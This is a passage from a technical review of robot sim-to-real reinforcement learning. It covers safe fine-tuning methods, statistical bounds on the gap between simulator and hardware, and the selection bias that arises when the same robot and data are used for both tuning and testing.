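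The version without the learned safety model used simulated safety scores without correcting them. Each score was the worst across several simulated worlds, which should have made it cautious, but the real puck still broke the limit in 4.4 trials out of 15. Kaushik and colleagues attribute this to a greedy search for reward with nothing to correct its safety predictions.

SafeAPT makes the search safer, but it does not measure the final policy's failure probability. The robot may have run that policy only once, and the result helped to select it, so an engineer would still need fresh trials.

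### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real: a backup policy that takes over

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a stage called the Lab between the simulator and deployment, for robots that navigate indoor spaces using their own camera. According to the paper, training in the Lab is more realistic than in the first simulator, and safety matters more. The Lab can itself be simulated (*SPiDR* describes it as a high-fidelity simulator), so much of the adaptation can happen before the real robot moves.

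The robot has two policies. A performance policy learns to reach the target, while a backup policy learns only to avoid failure. Training the backup policy also produces a safety critic, a function that estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if the backup policy takes over immediately. This uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. Leaving out the discounting used in training, the critic's value satisfies

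$$V(s)=\max\Big\{g(s),\;\min_{a}V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ after action $a$, and $g(s)$ is positive if the robot has already failed and more negative the further it is from an obstacle. The minimum picks the best available action, and the maximum remembers the worst moment along the way. A robot 30 centimetres from a wall that needs 40 centimetres to stop has not failed yet, so $g(s)$ is negative, but $V(s)$ is already positive.

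When the value passes a threshold, the backup policy overrides the performance policy and steers the robot away. This arrangement, called a shield, protects the robot during exploration as well as under the finished policy, so it directly addresses the danger of the tuning loop.

However, a shield is only as reliable as its critic. Suppose the braking cart from the previous section had a shield whose critic learned in the tuned simulator, with no margin added. At 1 metre per second, the shield would not brake until the cart was 12.7 centimetres from the wall, the stopping distance in the simulator. The real cart would roll 10 centimetres before its brakes engaged, and would hit the wall at more than 0.8 metres per second.

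For the finished robot, Hsu and colleagues add a statistical guarantee. As the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the policy depends on a random variable that selects a "skill", such as one of several routes to the target. Fine-tuning in the Lab changes how often the robot uses each skill. A method called PAC-Bayes, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", then bounds how well this mixture of skills will do in new environments. In a standard form of such a bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

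$$R(P)\;\ge\;\hat{R}_N(P)-\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\big)}{2N}} .$$

Here $\hat{R}_N(P)$ is the success rate of the mixture $P$ in $N$ training environments, $R(P)$ is its expected success rate in new ones, and $P_0$ is a mixture fixed before anyone used the training environments. The bound weakens as $P$ is moved further from $P_0$ to suit those environments. With 1,000 environments, a KL divergence of 5 and $\delta=0.01$, success in every training environment would guarantee an expected success rate of about 92 per cent in new ones. Guaranteeing 99 per cent would take about 80,000 training environments.

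The guarantees in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* are lower bounds of 70 to 90 per cent on expected performance and safety in unseen environments. They apply to an average over a mixture of policies and over environments like those used to calculate the bound, so one robot in one particular building could fail much more often than average. If the training environments are simulated, someone also has to show that real rooms resemble them.

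Hsu and colleagues tested the shielded robot in ten real indoor spaces. A test this small can expose a bad mismatch but cannot confirm a high success rate.

### SPiDR: a penalty where simulators disagree

SPiDR does its safety work during training in simulation. It starts from a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C(\pi,\xi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_W(s,a)\big].$$

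$D_W(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, the average distance one would have to move the simulated states to match the real ones. $L$ measures how sharply the expected future cost can change between nearby states. The multiplier is large, at 99 times $L$ when $\gamma=0.99$.

An engineer cannot calculate $D_W$ without real data. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement between simulated worlds. Before the simulated rollouts begin, it draws $n$ extra sets of simulation parameters for each training world. At every step of a rollout, it predicts the next state with each of these sets and adds up the variances of the predictions across all the state variables. Calling this sum $v(s,a)$, it trains the policy on the cost

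$$\tilde{c}(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

The policy then has to stay within the budget while incurring an extra penalty in any state where the simulators disagree. For a simulated pole that swings upright on a cart, they disagree most near the upright position, where small pushes have very different results. In the three simulated tasks used to test the number of predictions per step, eight or more were enough to keep the policy within budget, and using up to 32 barely slowed training.

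The safety theorem requires a penalty at least as large as the worst true mismatch. The disagreement meets this requirement only if the real dynamics are close to the average of the randomised ones and $\lambda$ is large enough. The guarantee therefore covers a training procedure and an assumed set of worlds. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that it does not certify the individual policy in its actual environment.

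The hardware tests used a small remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. The car had to reach a goal, and hitting an obstacle added a cost that rose with the car's kinetic energy, so a hard crash counted more than a light touch. The Go1 had to follow speed commands, and each step in which any joint was close to its limit added a cost of 1.

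Policies trained with ordinary randomisation, under the same budget but without the penalty, stayed within the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines. SPiDR's policies stayed within it on both. They also earned a higher reward on the car, because the ordinary policies often overshot the goal. With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, an existing method for safe training under uncertainty, it followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials, but RAMU's training used a single simulated world, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

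Two easier alternatives did not prevent safety violations. With a stricter budget in simulation, the real car exceeded its limit even when the simulated budget was zero. In a simulated test, policies still violated the limit after the throttle range in ordinary randomisation was widened from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9.

SPiDR uses real data to choose $\lambda$. The recommended procedure starts on the robot with a large, cautious value and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the starting value is large enough, the first real rollout is safe, a considerable advantage over most tuning loops. But the procedure deliberately uses up the safety margin. After five or ten trials, a policy whose measured cost just meets the budget could easily have a true cost above it. Those trials also helped to choose the policy, so they are not independent evidence of its safety.

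### When tuning has made the simulators agree

None of these three methods uses real data to change the randomisation distribution. An engineer might reasonably use SimOpt or DROPO to fit the distribution to recordings, then train cautiously on the result with one of the three, but doing this with SPiDR can remove SPiDR's protection.

*SPiDR* assumes in its appendix that the simulated next states always have some minimum spread, and acknowledges that if they collapse to a point, their variance will underestimate any mismatch. Its proof multiplies the disagreement by $2/c_3$, where $c_3$ is the minimum average distance of the predictions from their mean, so the required $\lambda$ grows without bound as $c_3$ approaches zero.

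The cart shows how quickly this happens. Suppose it brakes from 1 metre per second, and each simulator predicts what its speed will be a tenth of a second later. The real cart's brakes have not engaged by then, so it is still moving at 1 metre per second.

| | Average predicted speed | Error | Standard deviation of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, friction from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.51 m/s | 0.49 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
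| After tuning, friction 0.40 with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.61 m/s | 0.39 m/s | 0.01 m/s |

Tuning reduces the error by a fifth but cuts the variance by a factor of 300, which reduces SPiDR's penalty at a fixed $\lambda$ by the same factor. The prediction was about three standard deviations from the truth before tuning and about forty afterwards. Distributions this narrow occur in practice. DROPO fitted a box's mass to within a fraction of a gram, and DROID repeatedly converged on single values, which would make the disagreement zero unless the simulator also added random noise.

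SPiDR's instructions would partly compensate, because they set the initial $\lambda$ according to the typical size of $v$. With a variance 300 times smaller, $\lambda$ would start about 300 times larger. That would restore the size of the penalty, but the penalty would still be largest in the wrong places. The cart's simulators differ only in friction, so their predictions diverge only while the cart is braking. A stop from 4 metres per second takes four times as long as one from 1 metre per second and incurs about four times the penalty, although the tuned simulator gets the fast stop's distance right and the slow one's wrong. The penalty would therefore encourage the policy to approach the wall at low speed, where the simulator is most misleading.

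Adding random noise to every simulator would technically satisfy the minimum-spread assumption. But if the noise were the same everywhere, the penalty would also be the same everywhere. That amounts to setting a stricter budget, which failed on the race car.

Disagreement can still help when the simulator has a structural error, as long as the distribution stays wide. In one simulated test, the training simulator left out the forces between the car's tyres and the ground, while the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the budget. In another, the training worlds varied only the motors' strength, but the test worlds also varied mass and damping, and SPiDR again stayed within the budget. States that are sensitive to one parameter are often sensitive to others, so varying a few can reveal where predictions are fragile. An engineer who wants this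 protection should therefore calculate the penalty with a wider distribution than the one fitted to the recordings.

This problem affects SafeAPT less because its safety model learns from each real trial. However, preparing its policies in a single simulated world still led to 3.0 violations per run on the real arm. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real does not use a disagreement term, but a critic trained on a narrow, wrong distribution would trigger its shield at the wrong moment, as in the cart example.

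### Whether studies report violations during tuning

A final success rate doesn't show what happened during tuning, and it can also miss harm in the finished policy. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a policy may still place objects accurately on the real robot while breaking its force limits, or may trigger safety interventions too late. It argues that transfer from simulation should be judged on safety evidence as well as performance.

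*SLowRL* (2026) is an example of the reporting this would require. It fine-tunes jumping and trotting policies on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, while a recovery policy enforces safety. It leaves the trained weights fixed and learns only a small correction to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, a rank-1 correction has 512 adjustable numbers instead of 65,536. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, fine-tuning took 46.5 per cent less time and had almost no safety violations. The results come from both simulation and hardware, and the method adjusts the policy, not the simulator, so they provide little evidence about the safety of adaptive randomisation.

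*What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) covers far more robot time, with over 100 real training runs on a Franka arm, a Unitree Go1 and a race car. Its main claims are about how reliably a policy keeps learning after it moves to the hardware. Keeping earlier data and updating the policy less often helped, because the function that estimates future reward needs time to adjust to real data. More stable learning may well prevent some accidents, but showing that would require counting safety violations.

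Another way to reduce the danger is to collect data without letting the learned policy control the robot. In *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance with a Multi-Agent Soft Actor-Critic Controller* (2026), a conservative path-planning controller flew the drones while the system recorded their observations, and the policy then learned to imitate that controller. This avoids testing a half-adapted policy in flight, but the recordings cover only the situations a cautious controller encounters. Longer fine-tuning tended to make the policy worse, and the reported results come from the version that performed best in the real world, so they probably overstate the method's performance slightly.

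Few studies therefore seem to report violations during tuning. Of the four studies here from 2025 and 2026 with hardware trials (these three and *SPiDR*), only *SLowRL* makes violations during real-world fine-tuning a main result. *SPiDR* comes close, since it publishes the costs measured on both machines for each value of $\lambda$ it tried, including the ones that broke the limit. Four studies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole field. SafeAPT's table from 2022 is still the clearest example, because it counts the violations in every tuning run for both SafeAPT and the methods it is compared with.

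## Paired measurements that bound the gap between simulator and machine

SPiDR estimates a simulator's possible error from how much its simulated worlds differ from one another, but tuning can make those worlds similar and still wrong. It is more direct to measure the error. An engineer puts the real robot and the simulator in matching conditions, records what each does, and repeats this until the usual size of the difference is clear. The engineer can then add that difference to the simulator as a safety margin, or use it to correct a simulated score.

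Some studies compare the simulator and the robot over a fraction of a second of movement, while others compare their scores on whole rollouts. This choice affects how many real trials the measurement takes and whether the measurement is still usable after someone retunes the simulator or retrains the policy.

### The largest error in a random sample

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, compare one step at a time. They put the robot in a random state $x$, send it a random command $u$, and compare the state it reaches with the one the simulator predicts:

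$$g(x,u)=\big\|\,x^{\text{real}}_{\text{next}}-x^{\text{sim}}_{\text{next}}\,\big\| .$$

They repeat this for $N$ independent samples from a fixed distribution $\pi$ over states and commands, and keep the largest gap, $\Lambda_N$. Their theorem says that, with confidence at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$,

$$\Pr_{(x,u)\sim\pi}\big[\,g(x,u)\le\Lambda_N\,\big]\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon .$$

The bound is the largest of the $N$ sampled gaps. It can be too low only if all $N$ gaps fall below the level that a random gap exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. The probability of that is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With 90 samples and $\varepsilon=0.05$, it is $0.95^{90}$, or just under 0.01, so the largest of 90 gaps covers at least 95 per cent of new gaps, at 99 per cent confidence. The proof requires no assumptions about the physics or the shape of the error, but the samples must be independent.

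The team tried this on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot. In both cases the simulator treated the robot as just a point that moves forward and turns. To get roughly independent samples, they drove the robot to a random place, sent it a random command, measured the first step, and let the command run for a second or more before starting again.

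On the Robotarium, 600 samples gave a bound of 0.198 on the gap between simulator and robot, which should cover 99.5 per cent of new gaps at 95 per cent confidence. The bound exceeded the 99.5th percentile of all 2,400 samples the team collected. On the four-legged robot, 100 samples gave a bound with 97 per cent coverage at the same confidence.

To use the bound in a safety claim, Akella and colleagues add a random disturbance of size up to $\Lambda_N$ to every simulated step, then test policies in this noisier simulator. For each robot, they tried at least ten sets of controllers before finding one that was safe in at least 99 per cent of simulated rollouts, at 95 per cent confidence. Without further tuning, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 randomised runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot. On their own, these hardware results are compatible with failure probabilities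 of up to 7 per cent on the Robotarium and 26 per cent on the four-legged robot, at 95 per cent confidence.

The hardware runs therefore cannot confirm the 99 per cent figure, and the mathematics does not show that it holds for the real robot either. One reason is that the bound covers single steps, while the simulated tests lasted up to 200. If each step has a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding the bound, a 200-step rollout exceeds it once on average. To keep 99 per cent of rollouts entirely within the bound, adding up the chances over all 200 steps, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.00005. That would take about 60,000 samples at 95 per cent confidence.

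Another weakness is that the noisier simulator draws a new random disturbance at every step, so large ones tend to cancel out over a rollout, whereas real errors often push in the same direction every time. When Akella and colleagues explain the step from simulator to hardware, they write only that a controller that is safe in the noisier simulator should "likely" be safe on hardware.

The braking cart from the earlier sections shows both the method's strength and this weakness. Its simulator lacks the real cart's braking delay, and tuning compensated by lowering the friction. Comparing the two carts over the first tenth of a second after the brake command would expose the missing delay at any speed, because the simulated cart slows by 0.39 metres per second in that time and the real one does not slow at all. With disturbances of that size, the simulated cart would often hit the wall from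 1 metre per second, which would be a clear warning. But it would still stop in time in many runs, while the real cart hits the wall every time.

The bound can also be very loose. In one Robotarium step of 0.033 seconds, the simulated robot can move at most 7 millimetres and turn at most about 0.1 radians. The bound of 0.198, which combines metres and radians in one number, is about twice the largest change the simulator can predict, so only a cautious controller will pass.

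### A bound that depends on the state

A single number has to be large enough for the worst conditions, so it makes the policy cautious everywhere. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace it with a function $\gamma_i(x,u)$, which can be small for slow straight driving and larger for sharp turns. For each state variable $i$, it has to satisfy

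$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f_i(x,u)\big]-f_i(x,u)\,\big|\;\le\;\gamma_i(x,u),$$

where $f_i$ is the next value that a mathematical model predicts and $\hat f_i$ is the next value in a detailed simulator with random noise. The expectation averages over the noise.

The method covers the whole range of states with small balls of radius $r$. At the centre of each ball it tries every allowed command, runs the simulator many times and averages the results. It then fits the lowest function that lies above all the measured differences. The final bound is

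$$\gamma_i(x,u)=q_i^{\top}p_i(x,u)+L_i\,r+\delta_i .$$

The first term is the fitted function, a weighted sum of simple expressions that the engineer chooses, such as the speed or its square. The second allows for states between the centres, and $L_i$ limits how quickly the quantities can change from one state to the next. The third allows for the error in the averages. If the simulator's output has variance at most $M$, then by Chebyshev's inequality an average of $n$ runs is off by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $M/(\delta^2 n)$.

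In the main test, a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The same group's *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) had used a gap function that ignored the simulator's randomness, and a controller built with it collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. With the new function, there were no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The paper gives the probability behind this guarantee as 95.95 per cent, but its formula yields only about 57 per cent with the printed constants, so at least one of them may be a misprint.

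The guarantee also covers only the average path, which can be safe even when individual runs are not. If a robot in a corridor swerves 60 centimetres to the left in half its runs and 60 centimetres to the right in the other half, hitting a wall each time, its average path still goes straight down the middle. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave individual paths to later work.

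In practice, the new bound stayed at about 0.112 for each of the TurtleBot's two position coordinates, changing by less than 0.002 over the full range of commands. At top speed the robot moves only 0.01 in a step, so this bound is even looser than the Robotarium's.

None of these measurements involved a real robot. They compare a simple model with a detailed simulator, so an engineer can use them to draw conclusions about the real machine only if the detailed simulator is already accurate. A variant that represents the bound with a neural network, *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025), has the same limitation, and both papers leave real measurements to future work. The procedure would be hard to carry out on hardware, because covering the TurtleBot's states with balls of the stated radius takes at least 4.9 million of them, with 441 commands to try at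 each and 1,000 repetitions of every command.

### Adding an allowance to a simulated failure rate

A bound on movement errors must still be converted into a bound on failures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, avoid the problem by working with failures directly.

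Suppose that a policy fails in $k$ of $n$ independent simulated rollouts. The upper bound $\bar q_{\text{sim}}$ is the highest failure probability at which $k$ or fewer failures would still have a chance of at least $\delta$. It is at least as large as the true simulated failure probability with confidence $1-\delta$. If the real failure probability is at most $\alpha$ higher than the simulated one, then with the same confidence

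$$q_{\text{real}}\;\le\;\bar q_{\text{sim}}+\alpha .$$

If 3,000 simulated rollouts produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability in simulation is 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Adding an allowance of 1 percentage point for the gap between simulator and machine gives a bound of 1.1 per cent on the real failure probability. More simulation can reduce the simulation bound almost to zero, but the total can never be lower than the allowance.

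Leaving out the allowance can make the stated confidence badly wrong. Suppose a policy fails in 0.5 per cent of simulated rollouts and 1.5 per cent of real ones. An engineer who sees no failures in 299 simulated rollouts would claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the real failure probability is below 1 per cent. The chance of seeing no failures is about 22 per cent, so the engineer would make this false claim more than four times as often as the stated confidence allows.

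The same approach works for costs other than success or failure. To bound the cost that 95 per cent of real rollouts stay below, with an allowance of 1 percentage point, the engineer uses the cost that 96 per cent of simulated rollouts stay below. Vincent and colleagues, whose experiments were all in simulation, tested the formulas by making a four-legged robot's starting position more or less random than the bound assumed. Whenever the change in failure probability was within the allowance, the bound held at least as often as guaranteed.

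Vincent and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as given and say that specifying it may be challenging. Measuring it for the policy in question can take as many real trials as testing the policy directly. If the policy never fails in simulation, showing that $\alpha$ is below 1 percentage point requires showing that the real failure probability is below 1 per cent, which takes the same 299 real rollouts without a failure. Using $\alpha$ saves real trials only if an engineer can measure it on one policy and use it for others.

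An allowance for the simulator gap measured on one policy can be much too small for another. In OpenAI's block-turning results, two policies scored about the same in simulation, but on the real hand one made 27.2 fewer turns than in simulation and the other made 39.8 fewer.

### Using simulated runs to sharpen a real average

The methods described so far use real data to bound the simulator's error. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the real score directly and uses the simulator to reduce the noise in that estimate. This requires much less trust in the simulator.

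Let $F_i$ be the real score under condition $i$, such as how close a car came to another vehicle at a particular junction, and let $G_i$ be the simulated score under the same condition. The engineer has $n$ of these pairs, and $k$ further simulated scores $G'_j$ without real counterparts. The estimate of the average real score is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F_i-\beta G_i\big)+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j .$$

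This technique is called control variates. If the simulated scores in the pairs are higher than in the larger simulated set, the real tests probably happened to use easy conditions, and the formula lowers the estimate to compensate. A simulator that adds 10 to every score does no harm, because the error cancels between the two sums. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

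$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^{2}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated scores across conditions. If $\rho$ is zero the simulator is no help, but apart from the small effect of estimating $\beta$ from the same data, it does not make the estimate worse.

In the driving test, a simulator rebuilt scenes from recorded drives and ran the same driving policy in them. Combining 138 paired runs at junctions with 781 further simulated runs cut the variance of the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle by 82.9 per cent. Achieving the same variance with real runs alone would have taken 807 of them. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, so a better simulator would have added little. Even with a perfect one, the 138 real runs would have been equivalent to only 919, the number of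 pairs plus the further simulated runs.

The results for a four-legged robot were far weaker. The score was the error in following a commanded velocity for two seconds, and the correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07. Adding 400 further simulated runs to 200 pairs barely changed the variance of the estimate. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6 per cent, because 150 pairs were left for the estimate. They say that matching this result without simulation would have taken 38 per cent more real tests, but that figure leaves out the training pairs. By their formula, matching 200 real tests would take 195 pairs, 145 for the estimate and 50 for training.

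*Sim2Val* assumes that all the conditions are drawn independently from those the robot will meet in use, but engineers often favour interesting or dangerous cases when they collect data. It also estimates only averages, and a car's average distance from other vehicles may be 10 metres even if it occasionally hits one.

Setting $F_i$ to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise makes the average a failure probability, but this works badly for rare failures. If the true failure probability is 0.5 per cent, there is about a 50 per cent chance that 138 real runs contain no failures. The estimated variance and correlation would then both be zero, and the method would give a failure probability of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

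Two related methods for robot arms use prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that also corrects a large set of predictions with a small set of real results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) forms the pairs by recreating each real scene in simulation. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) randomly picks the scenes for real testing and calculates confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials. It calculates one interval for the average difference between real and simulated scores and another for the simulated average, then adds them. It assigns about nine tenths of the permitted error to the first interval because real trials are scarce. When trials are few and failures are rare, such an interval stays wide instead of shrinking to zero.

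### A correlation that someone has raised by tuning

*Sim2Val* uses the correlation across conditions for one policy, whereas Kadian and colleagues compute their sim-to-real correlation coefficient across policies. They changed the simulator's settings to raise that coefficient, so the tuning and the paired measurement are the same experiment.

In the scanned replica of the laboratory, the team gave the simulated LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, random movement errors modelled on measurements of the real machine. A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal, so the team used a measuring tape to check the robot's estimate of its position. Over 45 tests, the estimate was off by about 7 centimetres on average.

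Tuning raised the correlation for success to 0.844. For a second score, which also rewards short paths, it raised the correlation from 0.603 to 0.875. It also cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs of policies from nine to five. These figures come from nine policies, one type of robot and one laboratory. Neither the abstract nor the introduction gives a correlation for robots, scenes or policies that the tuning did not use.

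Nine points also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the points are independent, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844 after tuning, and about −0.55 to 0.75 for the 0.18 before it. The first interval does not account for the search, which chose settings for their high correlation on these policies. The improvement is still believable because sliding along simulated walls offers a physical explanation for the low original correlation.

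*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) later used the coefficient for tasks with a robot arm and a three-fingered robot. Results on a general-purpose set of simulated tasks had a correlation of −0.475 with the real results, so better performance in simulation tended to go with worse performance in reality. For simulations built to resemble the real set-ups, the correlation was 0.895. This suggests that matching the conditions helps on more than one kind of robot, but it does not test the settings that Kadian and colleagues chose.

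Leave-one-out cross-validation could check the tuned simulator settings for overfitting without new real trials. Each of the nine policies would be left out in turn, and the simulator would be tuned on the other eight and used to predict how the missing policy ranks. Checking the settings in a new building or on a new robot would require new real trials.

### When the simulator changes

A measured gap describes one version of a simulator. If an engineer changes the friction from 0.5 to 0.4, every simulated result changes, and the old bound may be too large or too small. The engineer can often compute a new bound from stored data. Each of Akella and colleagues' samples contains a state, a command and the state that followed, so the engineer can run the new simulator on the same states and commands and find the new largest gap. *Sim2Val* can also reuse its real scores if the new simulator runs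 the same policy under the stored conditions.

This works only if the stored data played no part in the tuning. Tuning fits the simulator partly to the noise in the tuning data, so it matches those data unusually well. Suppose an engineer fits five parameters to ten noisy measurements, using a simulator that is linear in those parameters and has no structural error. On average, the squared error on ten new measurements under the same conditions will be three times as large as on the ten used for fitting. Under different conditions the error may be even larger, because a fit does not necessarily hold outside the conditions it covered.

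For *Sim2Val*, tuning on the pairs can completely undo the correction. In the extreme case, the tuned simulator reproduces every paired real score exactly. If $\beta$ is also close to 1, the differences $F_i-\beta G_i$ almost disappear, and the estimate becomes the simulator's average over the other conditions, including any errors it makes there. The small variance would make this estimate look very precise.

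One possible repair is to account for the fitting in the statistics. The theorem that Akella and colleagues build on allows for $d$ fitted numbers. The probability that the fitted bound misses more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

When the gap is the only fitted number, $d=1$ and this reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Tuning one simulation parameter on the same samples makes $d=2$ and raises the number of samples needed for 95 per cent coverage at 99 per cent confidence from 90 to 130. Tuning 18 parameters, as DROPO did for the hockey puck, raises it to about 600. The theorem also requires a convex problem, in which any locally best solution is also the best overall, and robot simulators with contact and friction rarely meet that condition.

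Using separate data is simpler and usually requires fewer real trials. After tuning, 90 fresh samples are enough, regardless of how many parameters the engineer tuned or how. *Sim2Val* likewise trains its small prediction model on one set of pairs and calculates the estimate from another. An engineer who reuses these samples after each update will gradually tune to them too, which requires a different kind of statistical protection.

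### When the policy changes

Retraining causes a different problem, because a new policy may take the robot to states where nobody has measured the gap. Akella and colleagues' bound is not tied to a particular policy, but it does depend on how often the sampling visited each state. Suppose the simulator is badly wrong only near walls, and 4 per cent of the samples came from there. A bound with 95 per cent coverage could miss all of those errors. If a new policy then spent 40 per cent of its time near walls, the gap would exceed the bound on 40 per cent of its steps.

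An engineer can prepare for a new policy by taking more samples in advance. If the new policy visits every group of states and commands at most $c$ times as often as the sampling did, each of its steps exceeds the bound with probability at most $c\,\varepsilon$. To allow for a factor of ten and still cover 95 per cent of the new policy's steps, the engineer needs $\varepsilon=0.005$, which takes 919 samples instead of 90. Single steps on a robot take seconds, so this may be practical, but someone has to be confident about the factor of ten before the policy exists.

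Methods that compare whole rollouts usually need new real ones, because a rollout depends on the policy from start to finish.

| Method | After a simulator update | After a policy update |
|---|---|---|
| Akella and colleagues | Recalculate from stored steps, if the tuning did not use them | New samples if the policy visits different states |
| Sangeerth and colleagues | Rebuild the bound with new simulated data | Still valid for any state in the covered range |
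| Vincent and colleagues | Simulate again and justify the allowance again | The same, for the new policy |
| Luo and colleagues | Simulate the stored conditions again | New paired rollouts |
| Kadian and colleagues | Simulate all nine policies again | Run the new policy on the robot to check its rank |

Vincent and colleagues offer a correction for choosing between policies. If an engineer calculates a bound for each of $m$ policies and picks the lowest, chance tends to make that bound too low. Each bound should therefore have an error probability of $1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$ instead of $\delta$. With 20 policies and 95 per cent overall confidence, showing a simulated failure probability below 1 per cent takes 594 failure-free rollouts of a policy instead of 299. In a test on 20 plans for turning an egg in a simulated robot hand, the corrected bounds reached the intended confidence, while the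 uncorrected ones did not. The extra rollouts take only computing time, but the correction accounts only for chance in simulation, not for a mismatch between simulator and robot that differs from one policy to the next.

Luo and colleagues leave the case of a changing policy to future work. For now, an engineer who wants a *Sim2Val* estimate as precise as the one for junctions would have to drive another 138 real runs after each retraining. A full BayRn search trains 20 policies and uses 100 real rollouts, and 138 paired runs for each policy would add 2,760 real runs.

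An engineer who needs the measurement only for the final safety claim can avoid most of this work by finishing tuning and training first, then measuring once. That does not help during tuning, when half-trained policies are already running on the robot. Single-step measurements are more practical at that stage because an engineer can collect them with a slow, well-tested controller before any new policy runs. However, the samples would then come mainly from slow movement, and a faster new policy could soon leave the range they cover.

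## Statistical tests when tuning and testing share a machine

When a laboratory has only one robot, engineers may use the same rollouts, or the results of earlier tests, for both tuning and testing. Or they may run new rollouts for the test, but with the arm, objects and room that supplied the tuning data. New rollouts solve the problem of reused results, even on a machine that has already run thousands of times. They can't show whether a policy depends on the quirks of that arm or table, because they all share those quirks. Testing for that requires rollouts on other units and in other conditions.

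### Picking the best of ten versions

Suppose an engineer tunes a simulator ten times, trains a policy after each tuning, and gives each policy 20 real trials. Every policy is truly 90 per cent reliable. A single policy completes all 20 trials with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

$$1-\big(1-0.9^{20}\big)^{10}\approx 0.73 .$$

The engineer will therefore probably have a perfect record to report for a policy that fails, on average, once in ten runs. Another 20 trials of the selected policy would have an 88 per cent chance of including a failure. Shorter tests make a perfect record by luck even more likely. A full BayRn search tries 20 policies with five rollouts each. If each policy were 80 per cent reliable, at least one would almost certainly succeed in all five.

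If an engineer plans a test of a single policy in advance, 20 successes in 20 trials show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below $1-0.05^{1/20}$, or 13.9 per cent. If the policy is the best of ten, the engineer can use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error of 5 per cent by the ten tries. The bound becomes $1-0.005^{1/20}$, or 23.3 per cent. This correction still works if the engineer designs the seventh version after watching the sixth fail, as long as the seventh gets its own new trials. But the engineer has to fix the number of tries in advance and count all of them, including versions abandoned halfway.

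Retesting the winner usually takes fewer trials than relying on the correction alone. Another 20 trials without a failure would bring the bound back to 13.9 per cent, for a total of 220 trials. With the correction alone, the same bound requires 36 failure-free trials of the winner, or 360 trials in total if every policy gets the same number. The advantage disappears if the engineer responds to a failed retest by tuning and retesting again, because the final result is then the best of several retests.

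Testing for rare failures takes far more trials. Showing that a failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 fresh trials without a failure, or 50 hours at one minute per trial. A policy that fails once in 2,000 runs, half the claimed limit, would pass this test just 22 per cent of the time. Allowing for ten tries would require about 5,300 trials per policy.

### Checking several simulators against the same recordings

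An engineer who keeps checking new simulators against the same stored recordings will gradually tune to those recordings.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied this problem in machine learning. Developers usually check a finished model on a holdout set, which is data they didn't use for training. If they know in advance which ten models they will check, they can correct for ten tries. But in practice, the result for one model often influences the next, so later models are not independent of the holdout set.

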